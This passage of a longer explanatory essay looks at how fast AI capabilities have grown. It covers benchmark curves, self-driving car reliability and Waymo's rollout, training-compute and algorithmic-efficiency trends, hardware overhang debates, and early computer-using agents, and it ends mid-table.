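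The S-shaped curve used for capability indexes partly explains why scores rise so fast. If a test's questions are about equally hard, equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by the same factor. Roughly doubling the odds raises a score from 1% to 2%, or from 50% to 67%, so the same gain in ability can be hardly visible at first and look like a breakthrough later. Scores would rise more slowly on a test whose questions vary widely in difficulty.

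On this account, steady progress should multiply the odds at a steady rate. The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't fit that well. If we treat each score as the share of right answers, the odds grew by a factor of 1.7 from March to May, about 20 in the roughly two months to 9 July, five in the next two weeks, and then four by early September. The calculation is crude, because the score also depends on efficiency, and the rise from 0.26% to 0.43% between March and May could be noise. Still, the curve's shape alone doesn't seem to explain the burst that began in the summer.

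The first version of ARC-AGI provides the strongest evidence for a real change of method. Four years of larger and better language models had raised the score from 0% to 5%, and a reasoning model then passed 75% within the same year. The 50-step problem shows how this could happen. If a model gets 90% of steps right and learns to catch and repair nine out of ten mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 99%. It then solves 60% of problems instead of 0.5%, even though its first attempt at each step is no better.

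Such a change, unlike crossing a threshold, is an acceleration, because the same growth in compute now produces more progress. Epoch's comparison of growth curves supports this, since most of its measures rose faster for reasoning models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in grid puzzles, games and much of mathematics, but not in most work people do.

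Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, so their scores reflect both a better method and more computing. The o3 preview's higher-compute run cost about $2,000 per puzzle, according to TBPN Digest. It used 172 times as much computing as the lower-compute run but added only 12 points to that run's score of 75.7%. A year later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on the harder second version of the test for $2.20 a puzzle. Heavy spending helped set the early record, but it can't account for most of the improvement since.

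Repeating attempts has limits too. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times, it solved 46% of the problems at least once, but only one of those had not been solved in other experiments. ChatGPT Agent, the only system compared that had a web search tool, solved 14 problems that no other system did. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also notes that scores typically level off as a model thinks for longer.

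How much Astra gained from more reasoning depended on the harness. Under the Standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, while the total cost fell from about $38,000 to $26,000. Retaining what it had already worked out helped more than raising reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, which retained that work, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none.

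Method and compute are hard to separate here for the same reason as in Go, where Monte Carlo tree search made a supercomputer worth using. An older language model gained little from an hour of computing on one puzzle, because it hadn't learned to improve its answer by working longer. Once reinforcement learning taught models to do that, companies could spend computing they already had on harder problems. This resembles released compute, but a new method released it, and the scaling laws of 2020 didn't predict when that would happen.

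## Self-driving cars: a takeoff that did not come on schedule

In July 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles. Its program, RALPH, used a camera to find the middle of the lane from painted markings, ruts, discoloured strips of road and the car ahead. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5*. They also had to steer on newly paved roads without markings, and sometimes when the sun was low or shadows fell across the road.

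One of them, Dean Pomerleau, recalled in Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) that they had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. Twenty years later, in 2015, a car with software from a Carnegie Mellon spin-off did 99% of the driving on a 3,400-mile trip from San Francisco to New York. People drove about 1% of the distance, compared with the 1.8% they had steered in 1995. The later car had a harder job because it also controlled its speed, but it had far better computers.

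On a motorway in good weather, self-driving cars already looked nearly finished in 1995, and they still did in 2015. Even the early part of this history fits poorly with the claim that AI looks clumsy for a long time and then improves very quickly.

### From the desert to Phoenix

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004, and none finished. Five finished the next year. In 2007 DARPA moved the race to mock city streets, and Carnegie Mellon's car Boss won. Between about 2015 and 2017, carmakers and technology companies forecast driverless cars by around 2020. Pomerleau was a little more cautious in 2015, and thought commercial vehicles were probably five or ten years away.

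The forecasters were nearly right about the date. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. But the service was very small. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix that year, or about 200 miles a day for the whole fleet, according to *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

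Uber and Cruise gave up their self-driving programmes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise vehicle later dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that these two crashes were enough to shut down the programmes, though the crashes may not have been typical of how such vehicles behaved.

### Why a good demonstration proves so little

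Suppose one car has a serious failure every 10,000 miles on average, and another has one every 10 million miles. On a 3,000-mile trip across the country, the first has a 74% chance of no serious failure, and the second has a 99.97% chance. An audience would usually see both cars finish without a serious failure, although the second is a thousand times as reliable.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026. At 500,000 rides of that length a week, a fleet of the first car would have about 210 serious failures a week, and a fleet of the second about one every five weeks. Yet the first car completes 99.96% of its rides without a serious failure, so it would usually score 100% on a test of a hundred rides. Tests like those used for language models therefore stop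 being informative before a car is safe enough to consider as a driverless taxi.

Proving reliability also takes a lot of driving. If failures happen at random, a fleet must drive about three times the target distance between failures, without a failure, to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target. For a target of one failure in 10 million miles, that is 30 million miles. A hundred test cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would need six years, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever engineers change the software.

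Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles in the IIHS study, according to Smart Cities Dive. But a million miles was weak evidence that the cars were safer, because a fleet that crashed as often as people do would have two or fewer such crashes over that distance nearly a quarter of the time.

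Rare failures are harder to fix as well as harder to count. To collect a hundred examples, engineers need a million miles of driving if a car fails every 10,000 miles, but a billion if it fails every 10 million. Simulators reduce the amount of driving needed, but engineers first have to know which situations to simulate. Even if they halved the failure rate every year, this thousandfold improvement would take ten years, and almost every demonstration during that time would go well.

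### What more computing could buy

Faster computers surely helped cars recognise what was around them, as they helped software recognise what was in photographs after 2012. Whether driving itself improves predictably with compute is a newer question, which Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues studied at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by people. Each model received five seconds of a traffic scene and predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds.

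The loss fell as a power law of training compute, much as it does for language models. The curve flattened somewhat at the largest amounts of compute, and adding a constant to the formula improved the fit. The researchers don't know whether the constant reflects a true limit on how predictable traffic is, but they suspect it comes from the limited data and the simplified description of each scene.

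Baniodeh and colleagues then let the models drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or much shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures also fell as training compute grew. However, the largest compute budget was only a little more than a hundred times the smallest, a range they consider too narrow to establish a scaling law for failures.

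This supports the claim that more computing power produces a better driver. It provides little evidence about the last thousandfold gain in reliability, because the test counts excessive caution and collisions as the same kind of failure, and the researchers picked the scenes to be interesting and varied. The score therefore can't be converted into a rate of serious crashes per 10 million miles.

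The study also suggests why compute alone was not enough. With ten times the compute, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same compute, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model and needed far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues think this is partly because most recorded driving is uneventful, such as going straight ahead, so a model needs an enormous amount of it to learn the unusual cases. A 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, summarised in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

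Language models could learn from text that people had already written, while a driving company has to send out cars to collect data. Watching other traffic helps a little. In the Waymo study, a model learned as much from ten miles of other road users' driving as from two or three miles of a human driving a Waymo car.

A car also can't use extra computing on the road as freely as a reasoning model can on a puzzle. The simulated cars chose a new action every tenth of a second. Small models could catch up with larger ones by generating more possible futures, but the benefit shrank beyond a certain point. And a car halfway through a junction can't abandon a bad attempt and start again, the way a reasoning model can.

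### Crash rates by 2026

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 3 such crashes over the whole distance, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo also calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

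Teoh and colleagues made the main independent check. They read the crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles of driverless Waymo operation between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

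The check is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash.

These results are strong, but they apply to a narrower task than driving anywhere. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and the cities they cover get little snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. In 2026 Waymo also suspended freeway rides for more than two months.

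The cars still need human help. Hubbard's figures from the California regulator show that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. A car that needs help this often can still be very safe if it stops safely while it waits. Waymo seems to have reached the necessary reliability partly by accepting delays in situations the cars can't handle.

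### A threshold, then a rollout

Waymo's ridership looks like a takeoff at first glance. The table takes its 2023 and 2025 figures from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* and its 2024 and 2026 figures from Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*.

| Date | Rides a week | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5 months |
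| April 2025 | 250,000 | 5 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |

Growth has slowed, however. eWeek thought Waymo might reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if it kept growing at the earlier rate. Waymo's own target, in its *2025 year in review* (2025), was to get there by the end of 2026. In September 2026 it provided about 357,000 rides a week in California, up 50% in a year but only 8% above its April peak. If California stayed at that level, rides elsewhere would have to rise from roughly 170,000 a week in the spring to more than 640,000 to meet the target.

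The crash figures suggest that the recent growth did not come from a leap in driving ability. Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes with data from 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. These figures are cumulative, which hides recent changes, and the cars may have moved onto harder streets, so the software could have improved more than the figures show. Hubbard also reports that collisions of any kind in California fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in seven quarters, but a modest improvement in safety can't explain a doubling of rides.

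Waymo's growth is better explained by added cars, cities and money. It operated in 14 cities in September, after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in 15 by the end of October (Infobae, 2026, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*). Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. The division of its parent company, Alphabet, that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on sales of $372 million. In California, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove that quarter were without a passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before, possibly because the fleet had grown faster than demand.

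Regulation also affects the pace. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* says Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides in a few months, but moves much more slowly where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

Self-driving cars most likely crossed a threshold when they became safe enough to run without a driver. Waymo could then expand commercially by adding vehicles and cities, so the number of rides rose much faster than the technology improved. The driving record before 2020 can't show how smoothly the cars approached that threshold, because a person was usually there to prevent the worst failures.

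A general leap in the method would also have helped Waymo's competitors, as AlexNet's method soon helped other image-recognition teams. But six years after Waymo's public launch in Phoenix, InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that Tesla's robotaxis ran only in Austin, most of them still with a human safety monitor, and that Amazon's Zoox was running pilots.

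### Other physical and high-stakes work

Driving suggests that forecasts about jobs where mistakes injure people should allow time for testing. An impressive demonstration shows that a system can do the work, but forecasters also need to know how rare serious failures must be and how long it would take to observe enough attempts to confirm that rate. If a hospital could tolerate one serious failure in 10,000 operations by a surgical robot, it would take about 30,000 operations without a serious failure to show that the robot met that standard. Moravec's 1998 forecast of lizard-like robots by 2010 made no allowance for this kind of testing, because he based it on when computers would be fast enough.

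Some physical work should be easier to automate than driving. A warehouse robot that drops a box does little harm, so its owner can use it while it is still unreliable and learn from its mistakes. Other work may be harder, such as surgery, because a robot may not be able to stop halfway through an operation and wait for help, as a car usually can. Data may also be scarcer, since Baniodeh and colleagues describe collecting demonstrations for robots as slow and dependent on people.

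But the delay may not be as long for later systems. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so its fleet covers 30 million miles in less than eight weeks, a distance that would have taken a hundred test cars six years. A large fleet gathers evidence quickly, but a company has to show that its first machines are safe before it can operate a fleet that size.

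## The growth of AI computing since 2012, and how much progress it explains

Companies that train language models, unlike Waymo, could improve their systems largely by spending more on compute. Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012, and that training xAI's language model Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. That is about a billion times as much, or 30 doublings in less than 13 years. If growing computing power were enough to accelerate AI progress, progress should have accelerated in this period.

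### How fast training compute has grown

The table lists some of the largest training runs of their time, using the same estimates.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | |
| GNMT, Google's translation system | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 11-fold |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.5-fold |
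| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.9-fold |

The last column depends heavily on which models the table includes. Using a much larger sample, Epoch AI found that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. For models among the ten largest at their release, compute grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period but about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. For leading language models, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

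Epoch AI also tested whether the growth rate had risen. For notable models, no accelerating curve fit reliably better than plain exponential growth, though the data couldn't rule out an acceleration. For the largest models, the rate had clearly fallen.

Growth may have slowed because researchers had used up the spare capacity of existing computers. Before 2018, AI experiments were small compared with the computers available, so researchers who saw that bigger networks worked better could scale up quickly. To go beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI is not very confident in this explanation, but it fits the rapid growth after AlexNet.

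A year after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run by then would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A company may have trained a model that large without publishing the figure, but companies also use their computers for other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. In 2025, about half of it went to running models for users.

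### Where the growth came from

A company can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of a training run 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. (The three factors multiply to only 3.6, less than the measured growth of 4.2, because Epoch AI lacks some of the figures for many models.)

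Other figures support the estimate by Genewein and colleagues that spending has mattered more than cheaper computing. Epoch AI reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and that the performance a dollar buys has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together these imply that computing grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold, with spending accounting for about three quarters of the growth. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs have grown more slowly, by 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), but even at that rate spending contributes more than cheaper computing.

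If companies had kept their AI budgets constant and relied only on cheaper computing, as Moravec expected, the compute used for the largest models would have grown by about 50% a year instead of fivefold.

### Why steady growth should give steady gains

Compute that grows fivefold a year doubles 2.3 times a year, and at fourfold growth it doubles twice. As long as each doubling adds the same number of points to a capability index, either rate gives steady gains, even though companies add more compute each year than in all previous years combined.

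A company that wanted its scores to rise twice as fast through training compute alone would need twice as many doublings a year, so its compute would have to grow 25-fold a year instead of fivefold. With chips improving at their current rate, its spending would have to grow almost 17-fold a year. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million. If spending grew that fast, the next year's run would cost over $8 billion and the following year's about $140 billion.

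AI capabilities have risen roughly as steady compute growth would lead one to expect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using a method similar to the one behind the ECI. Although the method used no data on training dates or training compute, the capability of the leading systems rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Steadily improving methods would also produce a straight line, so this result alone doesn't show that compute was responsible.

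Progress on the ECI did speed up. According to Epoch AI, the record score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If we credit every gain to training compute, each doubling was worth about 2.6 points without reasoning and 6 with it. Training compute grew about fivefold a year throughout, so its growth can't explain the difference. In the earlier terms, k rose while n stayed about the same.

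### Telling compute and better methods apart

Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing the compute used to train two equally capable models. On the scale built by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, scores 1.66. Epoch AI estimates that the newer model took about a third of the compute, which implies that efficiency improved about 2.2-fold a year.

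Other pairs give very different results. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the same scale, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days earlier with less than a sixth of the training compute, scores 2.22. Claude got that score by reasoning at length, so part of its advantage came from using more compute to answer questions, not from training. A small model may also have learned from a larger model's output, in which case its own training compute leaves out some of the compute needed to produce it.

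Researchers therefore fit statistical models to many systems at once. A 2024 study estimated the steady yearly gain in efficiency that best explained the results of hundreds of language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the study's finding that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5 times a year. Compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period, so on a logarithmic scale it accounts for a little over 60% of the growth in effective compute, and better methods account for the rest.

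Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, so it is easy in this kind of study to mistake the effect of one for that of the other. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this would cut the 22,000 by about a factor of ten, leaving a gain of only twofold a year. Bengio and colleagues give a central estimate of threefold a year but say the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Ho and colleagues estimated higher gains than earlier studies did, and some recent estimates reach about 60-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, better methods account for about 40% of the growth in effective compute at a threefold gain, and over 70% at a 60-fold gain.

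### Two improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design called an LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so estimates that multiply such gains can be far too high.

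An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers estimate that the gap was 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. The benefit of most of the smaller improvements did not grow with scale.

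Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute levels of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and training text, which also matters more for larger models, contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

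This is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The researchers also used a plain LSTM rather than later versions, which might have narrowed the gap. Their total is less than a sixth of the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain. Better training data and better ways of splitting text into tokens might contribute up to another fivefold gain, but the researchers considered those estimates too uncertain to include.

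If the result holds, growing compute accounts for part of what looks like steady invention. Even if nobody had improved on the transformer after 2017, transformers would have beaten LSTMs by a wider margin each year as compute budgets grew. A study that used the LSTM as its baseline would have found methods improving every year, while one that used the 2017 transformer would have found no improvement.

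Researchers also use compute to find better methods. For example, it took hundreds of training runs to find the balance between model size and training data used for Chinchilla. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says companies need such experiments to be sure of a method before they commit to an expensive run.

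Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, express this idea as an equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Growing compute would then contribute to progress both by making training runs larger and by improving the methods they use.

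The equation leaves out researchers and assumes that more experiments always produce more ideas. Researchers had to invent the transformer, and a company with a lot of compute can still use it badly. Grok 4 was the largest known training run, yet the publication Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The 60% share for compute probably understates its total influence, because some of the other 40% also depends on compute, but nobody has measured how much.

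### What a hardware overhang would be

Since running a model takes less compute than training it, the growth in hardware has led some people to expect a sudden leap. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which the computers already exist when somebody develops the software, so many powerful AI systems could appear almost at once. If the software came first, while hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would stay rare for a time.

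Some people instead use "overhang" to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, but how much is enough depends on methods that may not exist yet. Others mean that developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger, as they perhaps could before 2018. In debates about pausing AI development, an overhang usually means the improvement in hardware that builds up during the pause and becomes available when it ends.

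Some people worried about AI have argued for advancing it as fast as possible, so that the best AI always needs most of the world's computers to run. They reason that no breakthrough could then suddenly make it possible to run thousands of copies, and society would have time to adapt. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a version of this argument in 2023.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect intelligence to have thresholds. Their example is the gradual change from ape to human minds, which had effects that were very fast by evolutionary standards. An AI that filled much of the world's hardware might be clever enough to invent far more efficient AIs. They think there is plenty of room for greater efficiency, since a modern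 data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. They add that the computers used for training can run copies of the AI once training ends, and that Altman himself went on to build far more computing hardware.

### How many copies a training cluster could run

To check the point about training hardware, suppose a cluster trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days.

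1. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Generating a token takes about 2, because the model doesn't have to run backpropagation.
2. With the same number of FLOP, the cluster can therefore generate three times as many tokens as it trained on, or 45 trillion in 90 days.
3. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so this is about 5.8 million tokens a second.
4. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second, which is several times faster than people read, the cluster can run about 116,000 copies.

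The number of parameters cancels out, so the answer is the same for a small model and a large one. Training a model of the same size on more text in the same 90 days would require a faster cluster, which could run more copies of the model.

The calculation assumes that the whole cluster switches to running the model and that its chips work as efficiently as they did in training. Chips are usually less efficient when generating text, because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. At a tenth of the training efficiency, the cluster would run about 11,600 copies. The calculation also ignores the extra work of handling very long texts. A model trained largely by reinforcement learning would need a different calculation, since much of its training already consists of generating text.

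The argument for advancing early fails even with 11,600 copies, at least for AI built like today's language models. A company that can afford to train such a model can run thousands of copies of it, and could run even more if it took over computers that others were using. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. With all of it, OpenAI would have had roughly seven to ten times as much compute, but it would have had to outbid everyone else for the chips.

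However, running many copies of a new model doesn't by itself cause a sudden change, because a company that releases a new model every few months was probably already running thousands of copies of the previous one. The change is sudden only if the new model can do something important that the old one couldn't, such as carry out research without help. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore depends on their claim about thresholds as well as on spare hardware.

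### Overhangs in other technologies

If progress in a technology stops for an outside reason while its main input keeps improving, the resulting overhang should produce rapid catch-up growth once progress resumes. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports that a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress found no good example of this pattern.

The closest case was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed. But the record never quite returned to its old trend before it stalled again. The capacity of optical cables also stopped growing for a time and then caught up, but the cause was a technical problem that engineers could solve only by making three changes at once.

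AI Impacts suggests reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers may leave the field during a ban. A pause would also reduce demand for AI chips, so chipmakers would have less reason to improve them. By contrast, carmakers trying to set the land speed record bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so engine development didn't depend on them.

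A reader objected on the AI Impacts blog that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. AlexNet supports this objection, because the video game industry had paid to develop the graphics chips it used, just as the aviation industry had paid to develop the jet engines. But AI companies now pay for much of the development of their own chips.

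The size of an overhang after a pause depends mainly on whether companies keep buying chips. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, a company with a constant budget would have about 7.3 times as much compute after five years. At the usual rate of fivefold growth a year, compute increases that much in about 15 months. If spending and the planned length of training runs also kept growing during the pause, a training run after five years would use more than 3,000 times as much compute. But investors would have to pay for enormous computers that they couldn't use for their main purpose until the pause ended.

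### What could slow the growth

The sums that AI companies now invest take longer to turn into working computers. Epoch AI estimated the delays for different sizes of investment.

| Investment in computing | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
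| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the time a project takes, so investors who want to see revenue before committing more money have to wait longer at every step. A simple extrapolation would have given OpenAI a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but Epoch AI expected these delays to push that to around 2035. Epoch AI acknowledged that determined builders can go faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size would typically take about two years.

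The slowdown had not reached OpenAI by 2026. The forecast assumed that OpenAI's computing would grow about 2.2-fold a year, but its capacity quadrupled in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that it committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. Growth has slowed in the industry as a whole, though. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of the world's AI computing has to double every year, which can't continue for long.

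Companies also can't keep making training runs longer, because a developer planning a very long run would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs account for a factor of about 1.4 in the fivefold yearly growth of training compute, so without them growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year unless companies added chips faster.

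Electricity is another constraint. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. More efficient chips kept electricity use from growing as fast as the company's computing power, which rose about 17-fold in that time. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. AI chips also need fast memory chips to supply them with data, so a memory shortage could hold back AI computing even if there were enough processors.

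Bengio and colleagues think that power and chip production could support current growth until about 2030, but they are less sure about money. If the cost of a training run starts at $500 million and keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, it will reach about $260 billion in five years. A better model may not earn that back. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, which took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, even though it was better than GPT-4 by about as much as scaling laws predicted.

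### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues modeled how slower compute growth would affect the length of tasks AI can complete. They assume that this time horizon is a power of effective compute and that algorithmic efficiency depends on experimental compute. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold, a time horizon that doubled every seven months will double every fourteen. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or about eight and a half years at the slower rate instead of a little over four.

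They checked the first assumption on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had trained several sizes with nearly the same methods. Time horizons did rise roughly as a power of compute but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers had to estimate many of the time horizons from other tests, and they don't regard the evidence as decisive.

OpenAI's own spending forecasts imply that its compute will grow at about the old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. If so, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% of the time seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for the 80% standard because AI is further from meeting it, so more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend without allowing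 for a slowdown and got a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range from under 3 to 30 weeks.

The speed-up in METR's time horizons since 2024 raises doubts about strict proportionality between compute and progress, because training compute kept growing at about the same rate. Either experimental compute grew much faster than training compute, or reasoning models brought more progress per unit of compute. If new methods can increase progress per unit again, they could offset part of a slowdown in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that extra research labour, human or AI, can't speed up progress without extra compute, and say their forecast would stop applying if AI systems proved otherwise.

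## Software agents: from clumsy to many-hour tasks, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 the AI company Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate an ordinary computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. It was one of the first computer-using agents open to the public. An agent is a program in which a language model takes a series of actions towards a goal, seeing the result of each before choosing the next.

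In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic warned that Claude's new ability to operate a computer was "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and recommended starting with low-risk tasks. Claude had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. To click a button, it had to count how many pixels away the button was, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*. It saw the screen as a series of still pictures, so it could miss a message that appeared only briefly. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped one recording, and all the footage was lost. In another demonstration, it stopped working on a programming task and started looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

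### Ordinary computer tasks

OSWorld tests agents on everyday computer tasks by checking whether the computer ended up in the right state. In 2024 Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks from screenshots alone, and 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps. The next-best system scored less than 8%, while people generally score 70 to 75%.

Later scores come from several versions of the test. Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives the April 2026 score in the table. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) gives both scores for Claude Opus 5, and *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) gives the two for OSWorld 2.0.

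| Version | Date | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
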